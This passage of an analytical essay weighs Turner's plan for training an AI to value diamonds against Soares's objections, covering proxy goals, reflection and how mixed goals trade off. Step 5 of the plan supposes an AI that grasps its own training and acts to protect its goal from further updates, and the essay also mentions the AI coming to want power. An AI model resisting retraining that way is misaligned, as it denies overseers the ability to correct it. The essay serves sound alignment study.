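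3. The trainers replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs, or a white shiny object, and penalize the robot for approaching. They can also look at which features are active inside the network and adjust the scenes until only the diamond feature separates the rewarded cases from the others.
4. The tasks get harder, from walking across a room to mazes and chess, and there is a diamond at the end of each. The trainers also offer gambles. They penalize the AI for taking two certain diamonds and reward it for taking a 50 percent chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average, so that it learns to go for more diamonds.
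5. The AI comes to understand its own training. It sees that further updates could make it care less about diamonds, which would mean fewer diamonds, so it acts to protect the goal.
6. Its various shards settle their conflicts and combine into a stable set of preferences, in which diamonds carry the most weight.

The plan never defines "diamond". Turner argues that it doesn't have to, because the AI's behavior depends on a concept the AI learned from the world, and the AI will steer towards typical examples. People can want diamonds without knowing how much impurity a diamond may contain. This is a serious answer to the demand for an exact formula. Pretrained language models already have such concepts, which makes the first two steps more plausible than they would be for a network that starts from random parameters.

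Turner's answer to the problem of changing world models is less complete. Turner expects the diamond concept to survive because every reward strengthens the computations that use it, and because a clever AI would want to preserve it. But the essay lists as an open question what happens when an AI that thought it was a robot discovers that it is a program spread over many servers. An AI that values being near diamonds would then have to decide what "near" means.

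The third step is a set of corrective cases. Such cases helped in the experiments with small agents, but the mice in walled mazes needed a great many. Turner's robot might need fewer, since it starts with a concept of diamond. In Brown and Young's agents, features of the first goal kept their value through later training, which gives some support to the idea that a goal learned early will last. A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* doubts that this effect is as strong in very large networks, because each update there changes the network only slightly and gradient descent strengthens everything that contributed to a rewarded action, which could include many rivals to the diamond shard.

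### Soares's objections

Soares, replying to Turner, first points out that training on diamonds alone would produce a simple robot that goes to diamonds, not a general intelligence. To make the AI think, the trainers have to give it tasks that require thinking, and the rewards for those tasks also strengthen aims such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

The chess and Go programs became very strong with a reward only for winning, so a simple reward can produce a capable system, but their skill covers one game. Turner's own story supports Soares here. By the end, the AI also wants power, some reward, victory in games and, weakly, human approval. Turner expects these aims to be weaker than its desire for diamonds because diamonds are present every time the AI gets a reward. That doesn't settle the matter, because the AI's curiosity could also be active every time, and the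 update rule gives credit to both.

Soares also expects the AI to learn near-substitutes for the intended goal. It might come to like glittering things, or stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds rather than there being diamonds. The sapphires and chairs in Turner's third step address this worry, and looking inside the network could reveal a substitute that the trainers hadn't thought of. How well this works depends on whether the trainers can create cases that separate diamonds from each substitute. This is easy for glitter but harder for closeness, because the plan rewards the AI for approaching diamonds.

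The deepest disagreement concerns reflection. Soares argues that once the AI starts to examine its own desires, the strongest one needn't win. A person may greatly enjoy mocking an opposing group and feel faintly uneasy about it, and on reflection the unease may outlast the enjoyment. In Turner's story, the diamond shard prevails because it has had the most training and takes part in nearly every decision. No experiment tests this, since the mice and the game players never examined their own goals. Evidence from people who change their minds on reflection points in both directions.

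### Many diamonds or only diamonds

Last, Soares objects that Turner has changed the problem. The original challenge was to build something that definitely optimizes for one simple thing. An AI that makes a fair amount of diamond and spends much of its effort on other goals would be some progress, but it wouldn't show that anyone knows how to aim a mind at a target.

Turner accepts the distinction. In a note added to the essay in December 2022, he stresses that the plan isn't meant to produce a diamond maximizer, and calls getting an agent that ends up optimizing a single quantity "extremely hard and anti-natural". So an optimist and a pessimist about training agree that an AI with only one simple goal would be very difficult to make, but disagree about whether an AI with diamonds among its goals would make many of them.

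That depends partly on how the goals trade off. Suppose an agent has a fixed stock of resources, spends $x_i$ on each goal $i$, and gives the goals weights $w_i$ that add up to 1. If returns diminish logarithmically, so the agent maximizes $\sum_i w_i \log x_i$, the best plan gives each goal a share of resources equal to its weight. An agent with 30 percent of its weight on diamonds spends 30 percent of its resources on them. If returns are constant, so the agent maximizes $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the best plan puts everything into the goal with the largest weight. An agent with 30 percent of its weight on diamonds and 40 percent on glitter then makes no diamonds. Soares worries about something like the second case, writing that the best outcomes for an optimizer often lie at extremes.

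The same uncertainty applies to human values. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares argues that if an AI cared about goodness only the way people care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Turner hopes for an AI that "really helps people, among other goals". It would be misleading to compare an AI that likes diamonds, along with much else, to an AI that has human values exactly right, because that holds the simple goal to a looser standard than human values.

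Both writers expect a simple goal to be easier to instill than a complex one when success is judged by the same standard. Turner says that replacing human values with diamonds was a real simplification and that the story would be harder to tell without it, though not fundamentally harder. Soares considers human values much more complex than genetic fitness and therefore "much trickier to transmit". Neither measures the gap, and the concepts a pretrained model already has could narrow it, or even reverse it for some values, such as politeness.

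Bostrom's original examples, however, were machines whose *only* goal was to count sand or compute digits of pi. To end up like that, a trained network would have to acquire the goal and lose every other aim that training strengthened along the way. A short description of the goal may help the network acquire it, but doesn't help remove the other aims.
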